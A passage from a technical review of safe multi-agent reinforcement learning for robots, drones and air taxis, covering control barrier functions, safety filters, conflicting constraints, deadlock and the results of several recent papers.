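Another difficulty is that the safety value is exactly zero for any run that stays safe forever, however wide the margin. The value is the smallest γ_h^(t+1) · h over all future steps t, where γ_h is a discount below 1, and in such a run every term is zero or positive and the terms shrink towards zero. A small error in the network's estimate can therefore make a safe state look unsafe. Since the true value is never positive, only estimation errors can lower the multiplier, much as with a budget of zero. Li and Azizan mention that other researchers add a term to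 the formula, but omit it themselves for simplicity. This term would restore positive values for states with a margin.

Li and Azizan tested MADAC on three simulated robots, each split between agents in two ways. The constraints included limits on speed and posture, and the Ant robot also had to avoid walls. They used five random seeds and compared MADAC with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian.

- On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, MADAC and MAPPO-Lagrangian were about equally safe, and MADAC earned more reward.
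- On the walking robot and on Ant, MADAC had fewer violations than MAPPO-Lagrangian and more reward.
- MACPO did worst overall and could not learn to avoid violations completely even on HalfCheetah.

Some of the gain in reward probably comes from the underlying algorithm. MADAC builds on HASAC, which reuses old experience, while the two older methods discard it after each update. HASAC also got much more reward than HAPPO on Ant without any safety term. On the walking robot, Li and Azizan had to raise the learning rate of the multipliers for both MADAC and MAPPO-Lagrangian, so MADAC did not remove the need to tune it.

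On HalfCheetah, MACPO was the safest of the three early in training but the least safe by the end. The other two learned to run fast sooner, went well over the speed limit and slowed down only later. A method that learns the task quickly can therefore do more harm during training than one that learns slowly, even if its final policy is safer.

Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024) offer a guarantee for training itself in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*. In their method, too, each agent improves its own policy, here by solving a constrained decision process, and the team adopts the change that helps most. They prove a bound on the number of samples the team needs to reach a Nash policy while exploring safely. The result covers fixed-length games with few enough states and actions to list in a table, so it does not apply to the MuJoCo robots.

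## Conflicting barriers in crowded spaces

In a crowd, an agent has to satisfy a barrier condition for every neighbour at once. The agent may have no action that satisfies all of them, even if it could always satisfy each one with the other neighbours absent. The cause is then a conflict between the conditions, whereas the full-sized cars at the junction ran out of permitted actions only because their brakes were too weak.

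Suppose an agent can step sideways by a distance u of up to 0.2 m, with positive values to the right. The left neighbour requires u ≥ 0.1 and the right one u ≤ −0.1. The summed penalty is

max(0, 0.1 − u) + max(0, u + 0.1)

For every u between −0.1 and 0.1, this sum equals 0.2. Moving a centimetre to the right lowers one violation by a centimetre and raises the other by the same amount, so the gradient is zero and the network gets no signal about which way to move, however large the penalty weight.

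Other penalties give a direction for changing u, but following it does not satisfy both conditions. The sum of the squared violations is 2u² + 0.02, which is smallest at u = 0, where the agent violates both conditions by 0.1. Penalizing the larger of the two violations, as DGPPO does, also leads to u = 0.

Suppose λ = 0.2, each neighbour moves 0.2 m towards the agent in every step, and a margin of 0.5 m remains on each side. If the agent stays put, both margins fall to 0.3 m, but the conditions require at least 0.4 m, so the agent would have to move at least 0.1 m away from both neighbours at once. The conditions contradict each other whenever the two margins add up to less than 2 m. That sum depends only on the gap between the neighbours, so the agent can't change it by moving towards either one. The sum was 1.4 m one step earlier, 1.8 m two steps earlier and 2.2 m three steps earlier, so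 the agent had to leave the gap at least three steps before.

Training therefore has to change the agent's behavior in those earlier states. Unlike a loss term that corrects only the current action, a reward penalty can do this, because every action inside the closing gap incurs the same 0.2·w penalty and the value estimate propagates it back to the decision to enter.

### Coefficients that change a group's behaviour

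A larger λ postpones the conflict. With λ = 0.5, the same state permits any u between −0.05 and 0.05, so the agent may stand still. One step later, the margins are 0.3 m and λ must be at least two thirds. After another step, they are 0.1 m, and even λ = 1 requires both u ≥ 0.1 and u ≤ −0.1, which no action can satisfy, so only the neighbours can prevent a collision.

The coefficient λ also affects which robot gives way. Suppose two robots have a margin of 1.0 m between them, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.5. If the second advances 0.3 m, the remaining 0.7 m still satisfies its own condition. But the first robot, which is more cautious, must keep a margin of at least 0.9 m, so it has to retreat 0.2 m.

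*Learning Adaptive Safety for Multi-Agent Systems* (Berducci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect with one controlled robot among others whose settings it did not know. With a fixed coefficient, the robot reached its goal in some simulations and failed in others because it was too cautious. The coefficient changed how assertively the robot moved, and the other robots' reactions could open or block its path. The best value depended on the number of robots and how much distance the others kept.

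Their method, ASRL, therefore learns the coefficient λ. A network takes recent observations and outputs a proposed action and a value of λ for the current state, which a safety filter then uses to correct the action. The proof that a safe state stays safe still holds, because the factor 1 − λ multiplying h varies between steps but is never negative. However, the proof requires a permitted action in every state, and Berducci and colleagues acknowledge that with several constraints and unknown partners, there can be states without one. They therefore only limit the probability of a violation.

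### A barrier from the best joint manoeuvre

Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, train a team to stay out of situations where barriers conflict. They begin with a barrier for two agents, which they compute by reachability analysis, a method for finding all states from which a system can still avoid danger:

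V = the smallest future distance between the two agents if both manoeuvre as well as possible

B = V − (safety distance)

The pair can avoid a collision exactly when B is zero or positive. For example, two drones 1.2 m apart fly towards each other at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 0.5 m/s². Each can stop within 0.25 m, leaving 0.7 m between them, so V is at least 0.7 m. With a safety distance of 0.5 m, B is at least 0.2 m. This barrier assumes the best possible manoeuvre, so it never marks an avoidable collision as unavoidable. The look-ahead barrier for cars assumed full braking, and DGPPO's barrier assumes the current policy.

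The researchers calculate V on a grid of states before training. For two air taxis, a state consists of five numbers (relative position, relative heading and two speeds), and the calculation took less than an hour on one GPU. A state for three taxis needs nine numbers. With 50 grid points per number, the three-taxi grid would have about six million times as many points, so they calculate V only for pairs.

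A state can satisfy every pairwise barrier even though no joint action from it keeps everyone safe. Control engineers call this a leaky corner. In one example, an air taxi flies at 110 knots towards two others that are both more than 1.3 km away. Every pair is inside its safe set, and the filters keep the taxis apart when only one of the two others is present. With all three, the distances fall below the limit although every taxi takes evasive action. Air taxis are prone to this because they cannot stop in flight and, at 110 knots, need a turning radius of at least 570 m.

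### Training a team to stay out of conflict zones

Choi and colleagues derive a simpler test from a second barrier, which assumes that the neighbour behaves as badly as possible. An agent has a way out if two conditions hold:

1. With every neighbour, the pair could still avoid a collision by cooperating.
2. At most one neighbour is close enough to force a collision by behaving badly.

The agent can then cooperate with that one neighbour, while the others can avoid the agent whatever it does. This guarantee covers only conflicts that involve the agent. Two of its neighbours may still obstruct each other while avoiding the agent, and ruling that out would require checking a combinatorial number of interactions.

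For training, the researchers replace the second condition with a distance R, the conflict range, beyond which even a hostile neighbour could not force a collision. The penalty for an agent is

sum over neighbours within R of (R − d) · d · (closing speed)

where d is the neighbour's distance. Neighbours that are moving away add nothing, and the whole penalty is zero unless at least two neighbours are within R. With R = 1 m, a single neighbour 0.6 m away that approaches at 0.5 m/s costs nothing. If a second one approaches at the same speed and is 0.8 m away, the penalty jumps to 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. The agent thus learns to meet others one at a time, and the penalty arrives before the conditions contradict each other.

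The drones use R = 1.0 m, which looks too short by the paper's definition. If two drones 1.2 m apart fly head-on at their top speed of 1 m/s, they come within about 0.24 m of each other even if both brake and swerve as hard as they can. An R of 1.0 m fits their nominal speed of 0.5 m/s better. A short range delays the warning in training but does not affect the filter, which uses B.

The first half of training uses no safety filter or safety penalty. The filter then comes on, and the safety distance grows from zero to its final value along with the conflict range. Choi and colleagues chose this order because a filter can block the exploration a team needs to learn its task. Nothing prevents collisions in the first half, however, so the schedule suits a simulator but not real drones learning from scratch.

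### One neighbour at a time

In operation, the filter handles the encounters that the policy fails to avoid. Each agent calculates B for every neighbour it observes and picks the neighbour with the lowest value. The filter then finds the smallest change to the two agents' proposed actions that satisfies the barrier condition for this pair. Both agents solve the same problem, and each carries out its own part of the solution.

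This filter enforces only the most urgent condition at each step, so it never has to satisfy two contradictory ones. In the sideways example, it might first enforce the left neighbour's condition and move the agent 0.1 m to the right, which violates the right neighbour's condition by 0.2. In the next step, the right neighbour's condition is more urgent, and the filter moves the agent back by 0.16 m. The gap keeps closing throughout. The filter cannot resolve such a conflict, so the policy has to avoid it.

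### Drone simulations and ablations

The researchers trained policies in nine ways and tested each over 100 simulated runs. The table covers two scenarios, one with six drones and one with three drones in a smaller space. In both, the drones had to pass two shared waypoints before their own destinations. The conflict share is the percentage of recorded data in which several agents were within the conflict range.

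| Training | Waypoints, 6 drones | Time, 6 drones | Conflict share, 6 drones | Waypoints, 3 drones | Time, 3 drones | Conflict share, 3 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 2.11 | 29.2 s | 21.9% | 2.14 | 19.1 s | 16.2% |
| No filter, conflict penalty | 2.26 | 28.6 s | 19.7% | 2.41 | 18.4 s | 14.9% |
| Filter without the gradual schedule | 2.20 | 29.1 s | 17.1% | 2.17 | 18.8 s | 13.4% |
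| Filter with schedule, no penalty | 2.33 | 28.5 s | 16.9% | 2.78 | 16.1 s | 11.8% |
| Same, penalty for unsafe values of B | 2.32 | 29.0 s | 15.8% | 2.54 | 17.6 s | 11.2% |
| Same, penalty for filter corrections | 1.74 | 31.3 s | 6.9% | 2.20 | 18.4 s | 8.6% |
| Same, conflict penalty (proposed) | 2.42 | 28.6 s | 15.1% | 2.71 | 16.9 s | 10.8% |

The filter was active in all these tests, and no drone broke the safety distance in either scenario, so the table compares the task performance of equally safe teams. The schedule made the clearest difference, raising the number of waypoints reached from 2.17 to 2.78 out of 3 for three drones with a filter and no penalty.

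The evidence for the conflict penalty is weaker. The penalty helped a little with six drones, but with three, the variant without it was faster and reached more waypoints. These differences are smaller than the reported spread of 0.2 to 0.3 waypoints. The paper states that training with the filter improved every measure, but in a third scenario with four drones, travel time was slightly longer in two of the comparisons.

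A penalty on filter corrections gave by far the lowest conflict share but also the worst task performance among the policies trained with both the filter and the schedule. Drones can avoid corrections by staying away from the shared waypoints, where the other drones are.

Choi and colleagues also compared their method with DGPPO and a hand-designed barrier filter. All three were trained with four drones. With four drones in the test, each reached at least 96% of its goals with almost no near-collisions. The second test used eight drones that started and finished along two parallel lines in random order:

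| Method, 8 drones | Goals reached | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|
| DGPPO | 100% | 9.1% |
| Hand-designed barrier filter | 93% | 8.8% |
| Layered safety | 100% | 0% |

DGPPO learns its barrier without a model of the drones, but layered safety requires such a model, so the comparison partly measures how much the model helps.

In the hardware test, three small Crazyflie drones flew through two shared waypoints and landed at separate places. A motion-capture system supplied their positions, and a single laptop ran the three separate policies. The drones finished in 12.95 s with the proposed policy and in 25.29 s with a policy trained without the filter. In the slower run, the filter kept one drone away from a crowded waypoint, so it had to come round again. The paper gives only one completion time per policy.

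### Air taxis over San Francisco Bay

The largest effect on travel time appeared in simulated air-taxi traffic, where Choi and colleagues assumed that central traffic control had failed during rush hour. In one scenario, eight taxis merge into a single corridor, and in the other, sixteen taxis use two corridors that cross. The taxis had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart, and their policies were trained with only four taxis.

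| Training | Merging: travel time | Near-collisions | Conflict share | Crossing: travel time | Near-collisions | Conflict share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 2.4% | 987 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Filter, no penalty | 618 s | 0.042% | 5.5% | 781 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Filter and conflict penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 3.2% | 661 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

Adding the conflict penalty to training reduces travel time by 27% in the merging scenario and 15% in the crossing scenario, and reduces near-collisions by at least half. Avoiding a jam saves a lot of time because an air taxi that misses a waypoint has to fly a full circle, which takes at least 63 s at its maximum turn rate.

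Training with the filter but without the penalty increased the conflict share in both scenarios, perhaps because the filter kept the taxis from learning that flying close together is dangerous. In the crossing scenario, it also more than doubled the number of near-collisions. The proposed method did not eliminate near-collisions either, as expected, since its guarantee covers only pairs of taxis. The simulations confine the taxis to a single altitude, so none can escape by climbing.

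### Joint skills, individual safety

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) separates choosing what to do from doing it safely. The upper level learns to choose a skill for each car: cruise, speed up, slow down, or change lane to the left or right. The lower level carries out that skill by solving a small optimisation problem at every step, with a barrier condition for each neighbour and road edge. It also learns the coefficients of these conditions, as ASRL does, but for a whole team.

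The experiments test the method in MetaDrive with 15 to 40 cars. A car succeeds if it reaches its destination without crashing or leaving the road. The baselines learn from a reward that includes penalties for unsafe driving. The last two columns show the average time, in simulation steps, divided by the success rate.

| Map | Success, best baseline | Success, learned skill choice | Success, random skill choice | Time, learned | Time, random |
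|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 48% | 99% | 94% | 165 | 212 |
| Intersection | 73% | 97% | 86% | 317 | 574 |
| Roundabout | 85% | 99% | 68% | 403 | 907 |
| Bottleneck | 75% | 99% | 65% | 241 | 923 |
| Tollgate | 11% | 99% | 91% | 369 | 713 |

The barrier conditions still apply when skills are chosen at random, so the difference between random and coordinated choice shows what coordination adds. This difference is largest at the roundabout and the bottleneck, where choosing at random lowers success by about a third and at least doubles the weighted time.

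Raising the baselines' safety penalties did not close the gap. At the bottleneck, one baseline's success rate was 9%, 58% and 18% with penalty factors of 1, 5 and 10. The strongest baseline's success rate fell from 75% to 72% and then 66% over the same factors. Ahmad and colleagues found no consistent relation between the size of the penalty and the success rate.

They also report success rates close to 100% from the start of training, because the barriers act before the cars have learned to coordinate. Most of the learned-barrier studies lack such evidence about risk during training. However, their safety theorem assumes that the cars satisfy all the barrier conditions at every step. It does not show that an action satisfying them all exists, which is uncertain in a crowd.

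Success at the intersection fell from 97% to 90% when lanes were 3.25 m wide instead of 3.5 m. Some cars that tried to change lanes got stuck until they were removed at the time limit, and others hit the road edge.

### Moving along a constraint manifold

The method of Guo and colleagues also gives coordination to a learned planner and safety to a fixed controller, but it does without an optimisation problem in every step. Its constraint h has the opposite sign, so a state is safe when h ≤ 0. The controller adds a variable μ ≥ 0 for the remaining margin and requires

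h + μ = 0

The combinations of state and margin that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The controller projects each planned action onto the directions that stay on this surface. The margin can shrink only at a rate that goes to zero as μ does, so an agent slows near the boundary, much as it would under a barrier condition. A direct formula gives the projection, and training took 8 to 10 hours, compared with more than five days for a barrier filter that solved an optimisation problem at every step.

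The safety proof does not cover the conflict in the opening example. It assumes that the active constraints, those with no margin left, limit the agent's control in independent directions, so an agent moving in a plane can have at most two. Two neighbours on exactly opposite sides violate this assumption because both constrain movement along the same line.

An ablation separates the safe controller's contribution from the planner's. Each cell gives the percentage of agents that stayed safe, then the percentage that both stayed safe and reached their goals.

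| Task | Simple goal-seeking | With safe controller | With safe controller and learned planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out over goals | 32.2, 32.2 | 97.6, 49.2 | 99.8, 87.3 |
| Reach assigned goals | 62.4, 59.9 | 98.8, 71.0 | 99.7, 71.9 |
| Form a line | 33.3, 33.1 | 96.9, 48.2 | 99.7, 85.8 |
| Reach goals, bicycle steering | 61.0, 59.2 | 97.2, 54.7 | 98.6, 64.7 |
| Simple 3D drones | 74.4, 40.0 | 99.6, 42.9 | 99.8, 93.7 |
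| Realistic 3D drones | 74.2, 74.2 | 98.6, 94.9 | 99.9, 99.2 |

In the spreading task, the safe controller protects nearly every agent, but almost half of the team stays safe without reaching a goal. With bicycle steering, the controller raises safety by 36 percentage points but lowers the success rate from 59.2% to 54.7%.

The planner improves success much more in some tasks than in others. In the spreading and line tasks, an agent may take any free position, so part of the improvement may come from dividing the goals better. When each agent has a fixed goal, the planner raises the success rate by ten percentage points with bicycle steering but by only one without it. Even with the planner, more than a quarter of the agents in both fixed-goal tasks stay safe but don't reach their goals.

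Because the controller does not have to learn, it also protects the agents early in training. Guo and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of agents became unsafe throughout training. They attribute the remaining violations to the time between control steps, the limit on how many neighbours the controller considers, and incomplete observations.

Guo and colleagues rank HMARL-CBF, which uses hand-written barriers, below DGPPO. However, Ahmad and colleagues, who developed HMARL-CBF, report high success and reward compared with DGPPO on three of these tasks.

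### Deadlock

Deadlock can arise even when the barriers do not contradict each other. Consider two robots that have to swap places and drive straight at each other. The filter selects the permitted action closest to driving straight ahead, which is to do so more slowly. If the margin starts at 1 m and shrinks by a fraction λ = 0.2 at each step, it is still 1.2 cm after 20 steps. Both robots have then almost stopped and will not reach their goals, although they have satisfied their barrier conditions throughout. A step to the side would solve the problem, but the filter does not select one unless the policy proposes it.

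In a crowd, each robot may also wait for a gap that opens only when another robot moves. More caution then reduces collisions but makes the standstill worse. A barrier reward can cause the same standstill without a filter if it penalizes agents less for waiting than for approaching one another.

Collision counts and safety rates cannot reveal deadlock, because an agent that never moves scores perfectly on both. The gap between the safety rate and the success rate is more useful. It is 48 points for the safe controller in the spreading task, but it also includes agents that were merely slow or took a poor route. The simple 3D drones show a gap of 34 points even without the safe controller, so caution cannot explain all of it. Rerunning the tests with a longer time limit would help separate the cases, since slow agents, unlike deadlocked ones, would eventually arrive.

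Travel time can also be misleading. If a study averages only over agents that arrive, it leaves out the deadlocked ones. If it averages over all agents, early crashes lower the average. In the tollgate task, some baselines had short episodes because most of their cars crashed early. Dividing time by the success rate, as Ahmad and colleagues do, corrects for part of this. The number of timeouts and the number of waypoints reached also show whether a team is making progress.

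Low speed is a useful sign of deadlock in robots that can stop, but not in air taxis, which have to keep flying at 60 knots or more. Deadlocked air taxis circle a waypoint they cannot enter, which leads to longer travel times and missed waypoints.

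## Training robot teams behind a safety filter

A safety filter can prevent collisions from the first training step, but the policy may come to depend on the filter's corrections. This is harmless while the filter stays on. If the designer wants to switch the filter off after training, the loss has to make the policy itself safe.

Cai and colleagues, who put the braking distance into the barrier, say they were the first to build barrier filters into multi-agent reinforcement learning. They trained two simulated robots to patrol a square with three obstacles. Over 25,000 training episodes with MADDPG, the robots had 12,634 collisions without filters and none when each had its own filter. The filtered robots also collected a high reward from the start, while plain MADDPG took 3,200 episodes to converge. This is weak evidence that the filtered robots learned faster, because most of the reward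 was for keeping a distance, which the filter ensures by itself. The robots kept their filters after training.

Leaving the filter on often makes sense. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that training behind a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance an agent eventually reaches, as long as the same filter stays on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses one filter throughout, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections.

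A central filter is harder to keep running for a team than for a single robot, because it needs every robot's state and proposed action at every step. It also has to check each pair of robots, which means 3 pairs for three robots but 190 for twenty. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found that the filter took 0.3 ms per step for three robots and 16.9 ms for twenty. That still fits into the 50 ms between decisions, so communication is probably the bigger obstacle. Separate filters, like those Xu and colleagues used when fine-tuning cars, avoid the central computation, but the cars still have to broadcast their states and routes. Gadipudi and colleagues use a central filter only in training. Afterwards, each robot acts on what it senses, without a filter or communication.

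### How a filter hides danger from the learner

Suppose a robot has a margin of h = 0.1 m to an obstacle, and α = 2 per second. The barrier condition allows it to approach at up to 2 · 0.1 = 0.2 m/s. Whether the policy proposes 0.2, 1 or 2 m/s, the filter executes 0.2 m/s, and the robot reaches the same place with the same reward. Training therefore leads to the same value estimate for all three proposals, which would be badly wrong if the filter were removed.

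Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this effect action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They prove that a perfect value estimate is flat in the direction in which the filter corrects an action, so its gradient does not move an unsafe proposal back toward the safe ones. For example, a policy that has learned to drive fast in open space gets no signal to slow down near an obstacle if the filter always brakes for it. A real network's estimate is never perfectly flat, and its errors may help or harm training.

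Recording the executed action instead of the proposal does not solve the problem by itself. The algorithm of Cai and colleagues does this, but its policy update uses the value network's estimates for the policy's unfiltered actions. The network was never trained on the results of these actions near an obstacle, so it has no data behind its estimates there.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, instead make the reward depend on the proposal. They train single robots behind a filter and add two terms to the reward:

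min(0, permitted approach speed − proposed approach speed) + exp(−(size of correction)² / σ²) − 1

The first term is the negative of the proposal's barrier violation. The second is an intervention penalty that never falls below −1. With σ = 0.5, the proposal of 1 m/s in the example receives −0.8 − 0.92 = −1.72, and the proposal of 2 m/s receives −2.8. Both proposals still lead to the same outcome, but the learner can now distinguish them because their penalties differ.

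Yang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random test environments.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

A robot trained with the filter but without the safety reward did worse, once the filter was removed, than a robot trained with neither. The unprotected robot had crashes to learn from. The safety reward accounts for nearly all of the final policy's safety. Adding the filter raises the success rate by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. The filter helped during training, when it prevented violations and sped up convergence. Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot this way. Without a filter running, it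 climbed 0.3 m steps and walked around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them.

The penalty weight can affect how much a policy depends on its safety filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to follow a figure-eight path that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. They penalised the squared size of each correction the filter made, and tested different weights for this penalty.

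| Weight on corrections | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, drones trained with penalty weights of 0.1 and 1 look slightly better than those trained with a weight of 10. Only the test without the filter shows that the drones trained with the two lower weights could hardly fly the path unaided. Even at the higher weights, the drones broke their limits once the filter was off, so the penalty preserved task success but not safety. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing the filter.

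The filter also keeps robots out of near-collision states during training, so the network never learns what to do there. Gadipudi and colleagues prove for simple dynamics that a run is identical with and without the filter as long as the policy never breaks a barrier condition. After the first violation, the two runs differ, and the unfiltered robot can enter states it was not trained on.

### Learning only from executed actions

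Gadipudi and colleagues address the two problems with two losses. The first is based on implicit Q-learning, a method for learning from recorded data. An ordinary actor-critic method such as SAC (soft actor-critic) estimates the value of the next state by asking its value network about an action that the current policy would choose there. Implicit Q-learning evaluates only actions that the robots have executed:

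1. A network learns Q, the value of each executed action, from the reward and the estimated value V of the next state.
2. V itself lies between the average and the best of the executed actions. Training gives a weight of 0.7 to errors where Q is above V and 0.3 to errors where it is below. If two equally common actions have values of 0 and 10, V settles at 7, because 0.7 · 3 = 0.3 · 7.
3. The policy imitates the executed actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than V. The weight is proportional to exp(3 · advantage), so an action with an advantage of 0.5 counts about 20 times as much as one with −0.5.

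An action counts up to six times as much in training if the filter changed the original proposal. These weights affect which safe action the policy learns to produce, but every action it imitates has already passed through the filter. If the network learns an average of several of these actions for the same state, the average is also safe because each barrier condition is linear in the action.

SAC could also avoid aliasing by filtering every next action in its value update. With the batch sizes used here, that would require solving 8,192 optimisation problems per environment step, which would take about three seconds.

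### Imitating the filter near collisions

The second loss fills the gap in the data by querying the filter in states that the robots have not visited. At each update, the algorithm queries the filter on 256 states. Of these, 40% are synthetic states in which robots are within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or each other and heading towards it. Another 30% are recorded states, and the rest are recorded states with random shifts in position and speed.

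For each state, a hand-designed controller proposes actions that lead to the goals, with a sideways component to prevent deadlock. The safety filter corrects these actions, and the policy learns to imitate the corrected versions. Gadipudi and colleagues call this off-support safety-filter distillation. No robot executes anything in these states, so querying the controller and filter causes no collisions. In DAgger, an older imitation method, the learner has to reach dangerous states through its own actions before an expert labels them.

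The full loss for the policy, apart from a term that keeps exploration going, is

10 · (error on executed actions) + w · [ (error on the filter's actions) + 10 · (barrier violation)² ]

with w = 50 by default. The barrier violation is that of the policy's own action in the query states, so this is a loss term and not a reward penalty. Gadipudi and colleagues describe it as a refinement at the edge of the safe set. Their experiments always switch the two terms in the bracket on or off together, so the gains they attribute to distillation may partly come from the barrier term.

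### Results without the filter

The simulated robots are discs with a radius of 0.15 m in a 10 × 10 m arena. They start on a circle, and each has to reach the opposite side, so all routes cross near the obstacles in the middle. Gadipudi and colleagues tested single-integrator robots, which set their velocity directly and can stop at once, and double-integrator robots, which set their acceleration and need time to brake.

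The filter was always on during training, and no run had a collision. The table shows test results for the double integrators without the filter. Each cell gives the share of episodes with any collision, then the share of robots that reached their goals, over 300 episodes.

| Robots, obstacles | Observation | Filter distillation | CBF-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | full | 0%, 100% | 4.0%, 97.3% |
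| 1, 4 | local | 0%, 100% | 2.7%, 99.0% |
| 3, 2 | full | 0.3%, 100% | 23.7%, 100% |
| 3, 2 | local | 0%, 100% | 22.7%, 99.3% |
| 3, 4 | full | 8.3%, 98.9% | 67.3%, 12.4% |
| 3, 4 | local | 0%, 93.4% | 44.0%, 11.4% |

The local-sensing policies also had no collisions with single-integrator dynamics, bringing the total to 1,800 collision-free episodes. Of these, 600 involved only one robot, although the abstract describes them all as multi-agent. The true collision rate in any single setting could still be as high as about 1%.

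CBF-RL works well for one robot, but teams of double-integrator robots trained with it collide in 23–67% of episodes. With four obstacles, these teams also reach few of their goals, and single-integrator teams reach almost none. Running without the safety filter does not explain the missed goals, because the teams reach only 0–13% of their goals even with the filter on. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the failure to the barrier reward, which they say penalises robots for approaching any constraint, when every route through a crowded crossing approaches one.

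The formula is less strict than this explanation suggests, since it penalises only approaches faster than the barrier condition permits. In these tests, a single-integrator robot can head straight for an obstacle at 2 m/s without penalty until h falls to 0.67 m. But the baseline adds the penalties for all constraints and penalises both robots for a violation between them, so the total can still be large in a crowd.

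The comparison is weak evidence of how good a barrier reward for teams could be. Gadipudi and colleagues adapted this baseline themselves from a method that Yang and colleagues built for single robots. They replaced its learning algorithm, PPO, with a multi-agent version of SAC and tried three penalty weights with one random seed each. They kept the largest weight because it gave the fewest collisions. That criterion favours caution, so the robots might have reached more goals with a smaller weight.

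Robots with local sensing were safer than robots that observed the whole scene. With four obstacles, the full-observation policies cut through narrow gaps and hit obstacles in 7–8% of episodes, while the local policies waited and left 5–7% of goals unreached. Gadipudi and colleagues conclude that local sensing is the safer choice, but the two types of policy also used different networks. The local policy uses attention to combine information about any number of neighbours, and it takes each neighbour's barrier value as an input. When the researchers gave this network an unlimited sensing radius, it still had no collisions in the same setting. The network and its inputs therefore seem to matter more than the limited view.

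### Which loss does the work

An ablation removes parts of the method in the hardest setting, which has local sensing, three double-integrator robots and four obstacles. It also tests the same policies with 16 robots and two obstacles.

| Training | Collisions, 3 robots | Goals, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots | Goals, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC only | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Executed actions only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
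| SAC with distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Both losses | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |

SAC policies trained behind the filter collide in nearly every episode when the filter is removed. Learning only from executed actions prevents most of these collisions with three robots but none with 16. This would be expected if it fixes the aliasing but not the gap in the data. Distillation then reduces the collisions with three robots to zero, with SAC too. The choice of learning algorithm therefore matters much less once the policy imitates the filter near collisions.

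The ablation also shows that reinforcement learning adds little with three robots. A policy that only imitates the filtered hand-designed controller reaches 93.2% of the goals, compared with 93.4% for the full method. With 16 robots, the reward raises the share of goals reached from 92.6% to 99.6%, but collisions also rise from 2% to 7%.

A smaller w gives the reward more influence:

| Weight w | Goals, 3 robots | Collisions, 3 robots | Collisions, 16 robots |
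|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.9% | 0% | 36.0% |
| 25 | 94.7% | 0% | 18.3% |
| 50 (default) | 93.4% | 0% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 93.3% | 0% | 1.3% |

Compared with imitation alone, adding the reward can raise the share of goals reached from 93.2% to 97.9%, but more than a third of the episodes with 16 robots then end in at least one collision. A designer who tested only the team used in training would choose w = 10, because all four weights look equally safe there. The default is not clearly the best choice, because w = 100 has fewer collisions than the default in the larger team and reaches practically the same share of goals in both tests.

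The relative weights could also explain why, with 16 robots, SAC with distillation has more collisions than the full method. Tripling the weight on executed actions has the same effect as cutting w to 10 and raises collisions to 36%. Collisions range from 1.3% to 36%, so the difference between 7% and 13% is too small to show that implicit Q-learning is the safer algorithm.

The filter removes the risk of training, but not the risk of testing whether the policy is safe without it. Gadipudi and colleagues tested the full-observation policies without the filter every 10,000 training steps. At first, the agents collided in almost every episode. With double integrators, the collision rate took 80,000 steps to fall below 20%. On real robots, these tests would cause the damage that the filter prevents in training.

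### From imitation error to a distance

Gadipudi and colleagues also prove how far a robot can cross the edge of its safe set if its policy imitates the filter imperfectly. For single integrators, let ν be the speed by which h falls faster than the barrier condition allows. With time steps of length Δt, they show that

h(next) ≥ (1 − α·Δt) · h(now) − Δt · ν

If the robot starts in the safe set and its violation rate never exceeds ν, then at all later times

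h ≥ −ν/α

With a violation rate of 0.1 m/s and α = 2 per second, for example, h never falls below −0.05 m. At h = −0.05 m, the barrier condition requires h to rise at 2 · 0.05 = 0.1 m/s. A policy that falls short of this by at most 0.1 m/s keeps h from falling further.

The total error therefore grows by less at each step. With steps of 0.05 s, a robot that starts at the edge (h = 0) can lose 5 mm in the first step and 4.5 mm in the second, and after 50 steps it is still less than 5 cm past the edge. If it lost 5 mm in every step, it would be 25 cm past the edge by then.

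A robot can cross the edge without colliding, because the barriers include a margin. With a margin of 0.1 m, the robot in the example still has at least 0.05 m of free space. The single integrators in the experiments use α = 3 per second, with a margin of 0.2 m between robots and 0.075 m to obstacles, so they can tolerate violation rates of 0.6 m/s towards each other but only 0.225 m/s towards obstacles.

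The imitation error, which is the distance between the policy's action and the filter's, limits the violation rate ν. For an obstacle, ν is at most this error. For a pair of robots, ν is at most √2 times the error in their joint action, so an error of 0.07 m/s keeps ν below 0.1 m/s.

A robot with local sensing cannot imitate the filter exactly, because the filter's correction depends on the neighbour's proposed action. Exact imitation is not needed to avoid collisions, because each robot can take responsibility for half of the barrier condition, as in the corridor. If each keeps its own violation below half of the tolerated rate, the two do not collide.

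### Why the training loss does not certify safety

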